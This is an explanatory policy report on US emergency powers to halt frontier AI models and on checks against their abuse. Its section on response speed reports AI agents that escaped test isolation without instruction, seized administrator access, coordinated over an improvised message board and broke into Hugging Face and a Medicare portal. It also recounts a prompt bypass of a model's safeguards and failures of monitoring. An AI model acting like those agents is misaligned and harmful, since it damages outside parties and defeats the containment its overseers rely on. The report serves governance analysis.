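# Emergency powers to halt frontier AI, and the checks against their abuse

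## What does it mean to halt an AI model by emergency order?

A halt order is a binding government order to stop or restrict the training, release or use of a particular AI model. Officials would issue one when they believe a model is about to cause mass harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by breaking into computer networks on its own, and that ordinary rulemaking or a lawsuit would come too late. The orders would apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which a few companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build. American lawmakers have only begun to write statutes for such orders. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a November 2026 post on a risk-management blog, lists three current proposals from California and Congress, none of them enacted.

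### From a training run to a hosted service

A frontier model starts as a training run. Thousands of specialised chips process an enormous body of text and other data, usually for months, and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in post-training, the further training that developers do after the main run. Post-training turns the raw model into a usable product and can give it new abilities, so a model can keep getting more dangerous after the main run ends.

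The finished weights are a set of computer files. To use the model, someone loads the files onto chips and gives it an input, which engineers call inference. OpenAI and Anthropic deploy their frontier models (make them available to people outside the company) mostly as a hosted service. A customer sends a request over the internet, and computers under the developer's control run the model and send back the answer. The customer never holds the weights. Other developers publish the files, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model without asking the developer.

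A company can also use a model without releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a chapter on European law, defines internal deployment as a provider making a model available for use only within its own organisation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists writing code, doing AI research and generating training data for other models as typical uses. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that developers will use all of the most advanced future systems internally first. A company can also release a model to a limited group. Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about 50 organisations in April 2026 and expanded access to about 200 in June, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). A power that covered only public release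 would not have applied to the model during those months.

### What stops and what carries on

When a developer obeys an order to halt training, the chips stop and the weights stop changing. But developers save copies of the weights at intervals during a run, so staff can still load and use the half-trained model unless the order also covers use. An order to halt deployment cuts off customers. The servers stop accepting their requests, and any automated tasks they had running stop midway, but the company can still use the model itself on the same servers. An order to halt internal use prevents that too, though outsiders will have trouble telling whether the company has complied, because there are no customers to notice an outage.

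*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats the capacities to restrict training, inference and post-training as separate. A government facing an existing dangerous model gains little from the power to restrict only training.

A halt does not undo what the model has already done. Code it wrote stays in use, and networks it broke into remain compromised. More importantly, an order to the developer does not recall weights that have been published or stolen. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a manual for pulling back a model after release, excludes openly published models from its scheme because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". The FRONTIER Act offers a partial legal remedy. An order under it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its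 outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and works alone.

A model might also copy itself to computers its developer does not control. Barnett and colleagues think shutting it down is relatively straightforward while it remains in data centres, but they are unsure anyone could do so once it has spread across personal computers. The last resorts they suggest studying include switching off parts of the electrical grid.

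The company usually halts the model itself. According to Anadolu Agency, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), another House bill, would require developers to build a means of shutting down their models and to use it when told to, but would not give officials direct access to developers' servers. TechTarget warns that such mechanisms may be hard to build. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that an expert panel in California wants large developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency.

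### The range of measures

Officials need not choose between doing nothing and switching everything off. The table runs roughly from mild to severe.

| Measure | What the developer does | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking some users | Closes particular accounts, or admits only approved ones | Service for everyone else |
| Disabling one capability | Filters out certain answers, or removes web browsing or the use of other software | All other functions |
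| Reducing computing power | Runs the model on fewer chips, or caps requests per hour | All functions, at lower volume |
| Suspending service | Cuts off every outside customer | Internal use and training |
| Stopping training | Ends the run, including post-training | Use of finished models and saved copies |
| Full shutdown | Stops running the model anywhere, for anyone | Only the stored files, and copies held by others |

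Most of the milder measures come from O'Brien and colleagues, who wrote for companies acting on their own initiative. The AI Kill Switch Act uses their term "deployment corrections" for its graduated list. They expected developers to combine measures, and two invented cases in their manual show how the choice depends on the threat. In one, users have turned a model into swarms of automated agents that run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The developer caps the number of requests per hour for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services, and that is enough. In the other, attackers use a leaked rival model to get past the filters on a hosted one and extract, among other things, a process for making airborne rabies. The developer considers keeping approved customers connected, but the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so only full withdrawal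 works.

The AI Kill Switch Act also lists moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, which would reduce the disruption for many customers. California state officials have recommended that any order use the least restrictive measure sufficient to remove the threat, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

A narrow order can halt a model for everyone if the developer lacks the tools to apply it selectively. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, and the company cut off all its customers because it could not check nationality in real time.

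The most extreme measure on the manual's list is decommissioning, which can mean destroying the weights. Unlike the other measures, destroying the weights is irreversible. Developers can restore a suspended model the same day if the alarm was false, but deleting it also destroys the evidence of what it could do. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead require a developer under an order to preserve the weights and the operating records.

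### One order from start to finish

Suppose thousands of businesses, including a hospital group, pay a company for access to its model. An independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed outside body that checks developers' safety practices, finds a way of phrasing requests that makes the model write working attacks on the control software of water-treatment plants. According to the company's logs, three accounts are already using this phrasing. Nobody knows who holds the accounts or whether other people have found it too.

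The IVO refers the matter to the official who holds the power, a cabinet secretary in the federal bills. Her staff repeat the test and get the same result in four tries out of ten. She decides on a provisional order, a short order based on preliminary evidence, rather than waiting for a fuller study. The order will require the company to block the three accounts and to stop the model from writing or running code for anyone until the company has a working filter.

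The company then receives a notice that names the model, describes the danger and the restrictions, sets a deadline, and states the conditions under which the order will end. The FRONTIER Act would require the notice to include all of this. If there had been more time, the secretary might first have given the company a chance to fix the fault itself.

The company's engineers have to make the change in every data centre where the model runs, including rented ones. They move the hospital group to an earlier version of the model, tell the remaining customers what they have lost, save the weights and logs, and confirm to the government that they have finished. Officials verify this by reading the logs, by visiting, and most simply by trying the attack again. Two weeks later the company has its filter ready, the IVO tries and fails to get past it, and the secretary lifts the order.

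Almost every step could have gone differently. The four results in ten might have been attack code that looked right but would not run. The three users might have opened new accounts an hour after losing the old ones. Or the filter might have worked, and the secretary, who dislikes the company, might still have found reasons to keep asking for another test.

### Licences, bans and voluntary pauses

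Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model until the government has approved it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of Senators Hawley and Blumenthal comes close to this. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a mandatory evaluation programme at the Department of Energy, with release conditional on compliance. Under a halt power, the developer may go ahead until an official intervenes. A delay in issuing a halt order therefore leaves a dangerous model in use, whereas a delay in licensing loses the company sales.

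American practice in 2026 falls between the two. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their strongest models before wider release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that, under one section, nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) nonetheless describes the scheme as voluntary but backed by the threat of export controls, and Conner (2026) calls it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

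A halt order rests on a danger in a particular model and ought to end when the danger does, whereas a ban covers a whole class of models and needs no finding about any one of them. *A Narrow Path*, a plan that Barnett and colleagues summarise, would use treaty and national law to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence for two decades. A developer could not escape this ban by fixing a fault in its model.

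Companies can also halt a model voluntarily. In September 2026, several industry leaders endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for slower development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A company can begin a voluntary pause within minutes, without proof or a formal procedure, and can end it just as quickly. O'Brien and colleagues point out that commercial pressure discourages such pauses, because a company that withdraws a model as a precaution may lose ground to competitors that do not. According to CalMatters, California's proposed shutdown power would apply where a company refuses to act, making it a backstop to voluntary pauses.

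### Two ways of being wrong

A missed halt is a failure to stop a dangerous model in time. The harm falls mostly on people who had no part in the decision, such as the victims of a poisoned water supply, who may never have heard of the model. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars in property damage.

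A halt is wrongful if the model was not dangerous enough to justify it. The developer loses revenue and reputation, but much of the harm falls on customers. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break the applications businesses have built on a model, and that in some industries this could lead to deaths. They expect the problem to grow as more users depend on each model. The painless withdrawals they cite happened early, before anybody relied on the models. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. A halt can also weaken cyber defence. Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, so halting a model of that kind takes it away from the people repairing software as well as from those attacking it.

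A wrongful halt can be an honest mistake or an abuse, in which an official cites a danger as a pretext for punishing the company. Customers suffer the same outage either way. Even in hindsight, it is hard to tell whether a halt was needed, because the public sees no disaster whether the halt prevented one or was never necessary.

The obvious protection against wrongful halts is to put a check between the official and the order, such as a fuller technical study or a judge's approval. Checks take time, and a little arithmetic shows the price. Let *p* be the probability that the model really is dangerous, *C* the cost of a wrongful halt, *r* the share of wrongful halts that the check would catch, and *H* the harm to be expected during the delay if the danger is real. The check is worth having when

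$$r(1-p)C > pH$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that *p* is 10 per cent, a wrongful halt costs 200 million dollars and a one-day review would catch half of wrongful halts. The left side is then 90 million. If a billion-dollar attack is equally likely on any of the next thirty days, a one-day delay exposes the public to about 33 million dollars of expected harm. The right side is then about 3 million, and the review is plainly worth it. If the attack would come today, the right side is 100 million and the review does more harm than good. The formula leaves out the chance that the reviewer rejects a sound order. It also assumes that the official reports *p* honestly, but checks against abuse exist because some officials will not.

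An emergency power to halt AI models is difficult to design because each check that prevents wrongful halts may also cause necessary ones to be missed. How many are missed depends on how long the check takes, whether it comes before or after the order takes effect, and how fast the danger develops.

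## How fast would a government have to act?

Two incidents from 2026 were recorded in enough detail to show how quickly events unfolded. In both, OpenAI's AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) broke into outside computers without being told to. In July, a large group of agents entered the production systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models and datasets. A few weeks earlier, one agent had got into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Neither incident caused mass harm, but the records give a rough idea of how long a government would have had to act and how little it would have known.

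### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can write working attacks on flawed software. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and a more persistent research model that it never intended to release. The agents had no direct internet access but could fetch software packages from an internal server. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, but the date when Hugging Face cut off access comes from Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's timeline.

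| Date (2026, UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to the package server, the first known case |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; an internal team notices some of this at about the same time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken administrator-level control of the server, and take it offline |
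| 7 July | Cyber tests resume on a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July | Agents extract internal settings from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 and run their first command on one at 16:07 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the intruders |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 shows unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems; staff begin stopping the test at 17:37 |
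| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code in one part of the company's systems to having administrator access across several groups of machines. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' records for METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and that about 700 of those joined the attack. More than 50 agents had found the board within a few hours of its first message. By the morning of 12 July, many of the runs had ended, including those of the agents coordinating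 the attack, and activity dropped, so the attack was partly subsiding on its own before Hugging Face shut the agents out.

That investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the company's own account is the only source for when its staff noticed things. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from that account that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. On 17 July, after the attack had ended, OpenAI was still contacting Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

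No official could have ordered a halt between 11 and 13 July, because none knew there was anything to halt. From 16 July the authorities knew of an attack, because Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not know which model was behind it, so even an official with full emergency powers would have had no developer to send the order to. By 20 July OpenAI was already shutting down the test. An order that day might have brought the full halt of the research model forward by five days. It might also have made staff search harder for copies, since they found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July. The gain would probably have been small, because OpenAI's list of key events contains no new attack after 19 July.

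The better opportunity to intervene came on 5 and 6 July. Staff knew by then that agents had seized control of a server, and an order to keep the cyber tests suspended would have stopped those agents from reaching the internet on 8 July. But an official would have had to learn of the problem within about two days and accept a compromised internal server, with no known outside victim, as sufficient grounds for the order. It looks very doubtful that this would have met the FRONTIER Act's casualty and damage threshold, since nothing either company has disclosed suggests that even the completed break-in came close. The order would also have had to cover internal use, because Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95 per cent of the agents involved to the unreleased research model.

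### The Medicare portal

The Australian case was much smaller and took much longer to become public. Someone at OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of the public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June, Australian time. It retrieved some unpublished statistics and, as far as the government knows, no personal records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed the break-in from emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese first gave the date as 18 July, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), but the documents put it a month earlier.

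OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past runs after the Hugging Face affair. On 10 September it emailed the Australian government at an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there first saw the email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. They began testing the claim on Monday, confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September. According to KBIA, the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave a technical briefing three days later.

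Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had held back from informing people because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He now thinks it is better to inform people even when the facts are incomplete. He also agreed that the break-in might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

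A halt order issued on the day of the email would have come 83 days after the break-in. By then the useful step was to close the portal, which required no power over OpenAI. Discovery in June might have mattered much more, because OpenAI would have known, three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, that one of its agents had broken into someone else's system.

### Where the time went

| Delay | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
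|---|---|---|
| Break-in to detection by OpenAI | 8 days | Up to 54 days |
| Detection to telling the victim | 1 day | At least 29 days |
| Telling the victim to the main protective step | 5 days, until the full halt of the research model | 5 days, until the portal closed |

Counting from the break-in, detection was the longest delay in both cases, but in the Hugging Face case an even longer delay came before the break-in. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet, about 46 days before the agents used that ability against another company. The difficulty during those weeks was deciding what to do. People had evidence that the isolation was failing, but the one time they interrupted the cyber tests, they resumed them within two days. OpenAI's explanation is that the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' message board.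 A government would have faced the same difficulty with less information.

In both cases, officials learned of the danger long after it had passed, so the ability to issue an order within an hour would have made almost no difference. The speed of an order matters only if somebody has a duty to report early to a person who will read the report.

Two incidents at one company can't show what is typical. They probably make detection look faster than it is, because incidents that nobody has noticed yet can't be counted. According to Information Age, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents and is spending over $500,000 a day searching old records for others.

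### Hours, weeks and months

A running agent can do damage within hours. On 19 July, OpenAI staff began stopping the test five and a half hours after the first alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. One completed its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began. A government could not have stopped the test sooner, so the first stop has to come from the company's staff or an automatic mechanism. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging dangerous behaviour, and to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30. It also claims that its new monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. A government can require such arrangements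 in advance, then issue its own order later to keep the model off or extend the halt to related models.

Misuse of a released model usually takes longer to develop, because people have to get past the safeguards and then plan and carry out something harmful. This probably takes days or weeks, although a published method for defeating the safeguards could spread within hours. Repairing the safeguards takes a similar time. According to The Stack, Anthropic re-released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on 30 June with stronger filters against cyber misuse, the same month the Commerce Department restricted them. The company admitted that it had deliberately set the filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless.

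Officials therefore have time to repeat a test and hear the company's reply, but each day of restriction does some harm. Hugging Face had a similar problem in July, when its investigators tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models. The models' filters could not distinguish the investigators from attackers and blocked the work, so they had to switch to GLM-5.2, an openly published model, running on their own machines. A defender without a substitute ready would have lost time in the middle of an attack.

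A dangerous capability can take months to emerge in training. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training records, it found that the agents' probing of forbidden infrastructure had increased during a run, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply. The break-in at Hugging Face came 82 days after the first stray file appeared on the package server. That is long enough for a proper technical study and a hearing if someone is watching the measurements at the time, but OpenAI found these trends only afterwards.

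These speeds do not correspond to stages in a model's life, and an unreleased model does not always leave months to deliberate. If even a half-trained model can reach other people's computers, a government has to act within hours. The agents that first tried to get onto the internet in May were in training runs, and the ones that attacked Hugging Face were in a test.

### What a day of delay costs

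How long officials can afford to wait for a check depends on the harm each day brings. Counting both costs by the day builds this into the earlier formula for weighing a check. With *p* still the chance that the danger is real, let *h* be the harm per day of delay, *d* the days the check takes, *q* the share of wrongful orders it stops, *C* the daily cost of a wrongful halt and *D* its length in days. A check before the order takes effect is then worth having when

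$$(1-p)\,q\,C\,D > p\,h\,d$$

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the danger has a 20 per cent chance of being real, a check stops half of wrongful orders, and a wrongful halt costs 50 million dollars a day for 45 days. The check's expected saving is 0.8 × 0.5 × 50 million × 45, or 900 million dollars. If a real danger would do 500 million dollars of harm a day, a one-day check has an expected cost of 0.2 × 500 million, or 100 million, and is clearly worth it. If the harm is 20 billion a day, a one-day check costs 4 billion, which is more than it saves, but a two-hour check costs only about 333 million and is worth it. The check breaks even at about five and a half hours for the 20-billion danger and nine days for the 500-million one.

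The length of the halt matters as much as its daily cost. If the law capped an order at 14 days instead of 45, the expected saving from a prior check would fall to 280 million dollars, which would no longer justify even the two-hour check against the larger danger. A short cap partly replaces a prior check, because a wrongful order does less damage before it lapses.

All of this depends on early estimates, which are often wrong. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June were in effect assuming that *p* or *h* was very low. The formula also assumes that harm is spread evenly over time, which isn't true of real attacks. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists 7,677 of the attack's roughly 17,600 recorded actions on 11 July. Waiting a day for a check that morning would have let through the worst of the attack, while the same wait on 13 July would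 have allowed very little further harm.

Some harms, such as deaths and the theft of model weights, do not belong in such a sum because they are irreversible. After a mistaken halt, a company can resume service and a government can compensate it. This is a reason to act sooner than the formula suggests when the feared harm is irreversible.

Deterrence is also missing, and it affects both developers and officials. A developer that expects an order within hours has more reason to stop a dangerous model itself. An official who expects a reviewer to recognize a pretext may never write the order, so a check can be valuable even if it never rejects one.

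The formula also counts only the days of lost service, but an abusive halt would do political damage that lasts longer. Other companies might report fewer incidents for fear of giving a hostile administration an excuse to halt them, and the public might dismiss the next warning as another pretext. An administration could even get its way just by threatening a halt, and a reviewer would then have no order to examine.

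## What powers does the US government already have, and how were they used in June 2026?

Congress has never passed a law for halting AI models. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department used an export law to get two of Anthropic's models switched off for every customer in the world within one evening, which is as fast as any emergency power would need to work. Officials had to show very little before acting, and no judge ruled on the order. The same law would have been nearly useless against the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face a month later.

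### Eighteen days of controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend their software. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if it looks like hacking.

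At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. It faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relies on a copy seen by Bloomberg News. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including some Anthropic employees, but not permanent residents. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic could not sort its users that quickly, so Americans lost access too. So did the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, according to The Next Web's *Legion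 LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two stages. His second letter, dated 26 June, dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

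### How an export rule stopped service at home

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main US export control system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can impose a control by public rule, usually after inviting comments. It can also send a company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. BIS used one in August 2022 to restrict the chipmaker Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes such letters as fairly common in the chip trade, where they concern particular buyers.

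An export rule can apply inside the United States because of the "deemed export" doctrine. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the country, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country. For example, releasing it to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco counts as an export to Canada.

Commerce then had to treat the use of a hosted model as a release of the technology, although customers never receive the weights. This is the weakest part of its legal theory. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The House of Representatives also passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that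 the House thought this necessary because the controls had not traditionally covered such access.

Commerce could answer that access lets a rival copy the model through distillation, which means asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code. If the chance of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make a chat with a model one.

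The government has better arguments than that one. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless notes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible software and technology as well as goods. A model that can write cyberattacks also plainly has military uses. Rozenshtein suggests that some of the models' answers might be controlled technology, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for a cyberweapon could qualify. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, so it also stopped foreign customers from using Fable 5 for tasks like drafting a contract.

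The grounds Lutnick cited also fit the restrictions only loosely. He cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the concern about military intelligence a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using that rule to restrict every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

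### The security case and the suspicion of punishment

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Rozenshtein summarises the administration's side, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. Sacks said a trusted partner had demonstrated a bypass serious enough to make a cyberweapon work. He said Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that they issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort.

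Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He was responding to a question about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, and he would neither confirm nor deny the report. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models. Lutnick's first letter contained no technical findings.

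Anthropic repeated the Amazon test on other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If that is right, Fable 5 gave an attacker almost nothing new. When officials weigh the harm from a delay, they should count only what an attacker could not do just as well with another model. By that measure, a day's delay would have done very little harm, and there was time to hear the company. Anthropic had already made the argument in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the day of the order, so a hearing of a few hours would have been enough to raise it. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

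Anthropic was judging its own product, though, and there is a better argument for the order than the handful of flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 beats all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards keep that ability from the public. Someone found a gap in those safeguards within days of the release, and officials could reasonably fear that a wider one would follow. Anthropic itself thinks people will probably eventually find universal jailbreaks, which are bypasses that unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

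On the other hand, outside testers and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak. By Anthropic's account, CAISI researchers have since tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If the government's own testers believed this about the original safeguards, it is hard to explain why the models had to go offline within 90 minutes.

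Many people suspected a different motive. Anthropic was already suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the export order proof that he had been right to throw the company out. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. The 30 June letter went to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, rather than to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, with whom the administration had quarrelled.

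None of this proves a pretext. Hegseth runs a different department, and Kessler told Congress that an "is informed" letter does not need the sign-off from State, Defense and Energy that licence decisions involve. The complaint came from an investor who stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at first. OpenAI agreed, whereas Amodei had turned down a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, so Anthropic's harsher treatment might reflect his refusal more than a grudge.

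The most likely explanation seems to be that officials had a real but modest security concern and handled it more harshly because relations were already bad. The public evidence doesn't rule out a purely technical or purely punitive decision. A dated evaluation showing what CAISI knew on 12 June would help settle the question.

### What Anthropic gave to get the models back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The agreement included more than this repair, so the halt did not end solely because the developer had fixed the fault.

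According to Spencer Fane, the letter of 30 June also lists Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to new models, assign teams of staff to shared government priorities, and provide a large amount of computing power for government research. Some of this continued existing cooperation, but providing computing power for research does not close a gap in a filter, and a company whose best products are offline is badly placed to refuse such requests.

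Commerce had reasons to settle too. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Even so, Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, whose exact terms are not public. The letter contained no criteria for restoring it and no guarantee of a hearing or appeal.

This threat also changed the meaning of the executive order of 2 June, which had set up the voluntary scheme for testing new models before release. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for deciding which models the scheme covers, and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But at the July hearing, Kessler said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's process.

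A developer may still decline the tests, but Anthropic's treatment has shown the risk of doing so. The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI had certainly taken note of that treatment when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6. Because OpenAI had complied with a request, it had no order to challenge in court. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

### Why no court ruled on the order

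A company can normally challenge a federal agency's decision in court under the Administrative Procedure Act. The judge then considers, among other things, whether the agency weighed the evidence and gave a reasonable explanation. But section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code exempts decisions under the export-control statute from most of that Act, including its chapter on judicial review. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds what the statute allows, but it can't bring the ordinary claim that the evidence didn't support the decision, which is the claim most likely to expose a pretext.

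Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, challenged the order in a lawsuit filed in Washington on 23 June. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It argued that the order exceeded the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and that no existing control covers access to cloud-hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction suspending it in the meantime.

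Anthropic stayed out of the case and publicly thanked the administration for working on a solution. It had shown it was willing to sue when it took the Pentagon to court, but negotiation probably looked quicker this time, and Anthropic had just filed papers for a stock market listing.

Commerce withdrew the order seven days after Legion sued. Legion then dropped the case (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so the court never decided whether access to a model is an export. The next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty. An administration can protect a doubtful legal theory by lifting each order before a judge rules, and customers bear the losses while the order is in force.

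### Emergency economic powers after the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the broadest of the other candidates. It lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, once he has declared a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. According to the Institute for Law & AI, IEEPA was the sole or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies that presidents had declared under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A suitable emergency declaration may already exist, since a 2015 order declared an emergency over malicious cyber activity from abroad.

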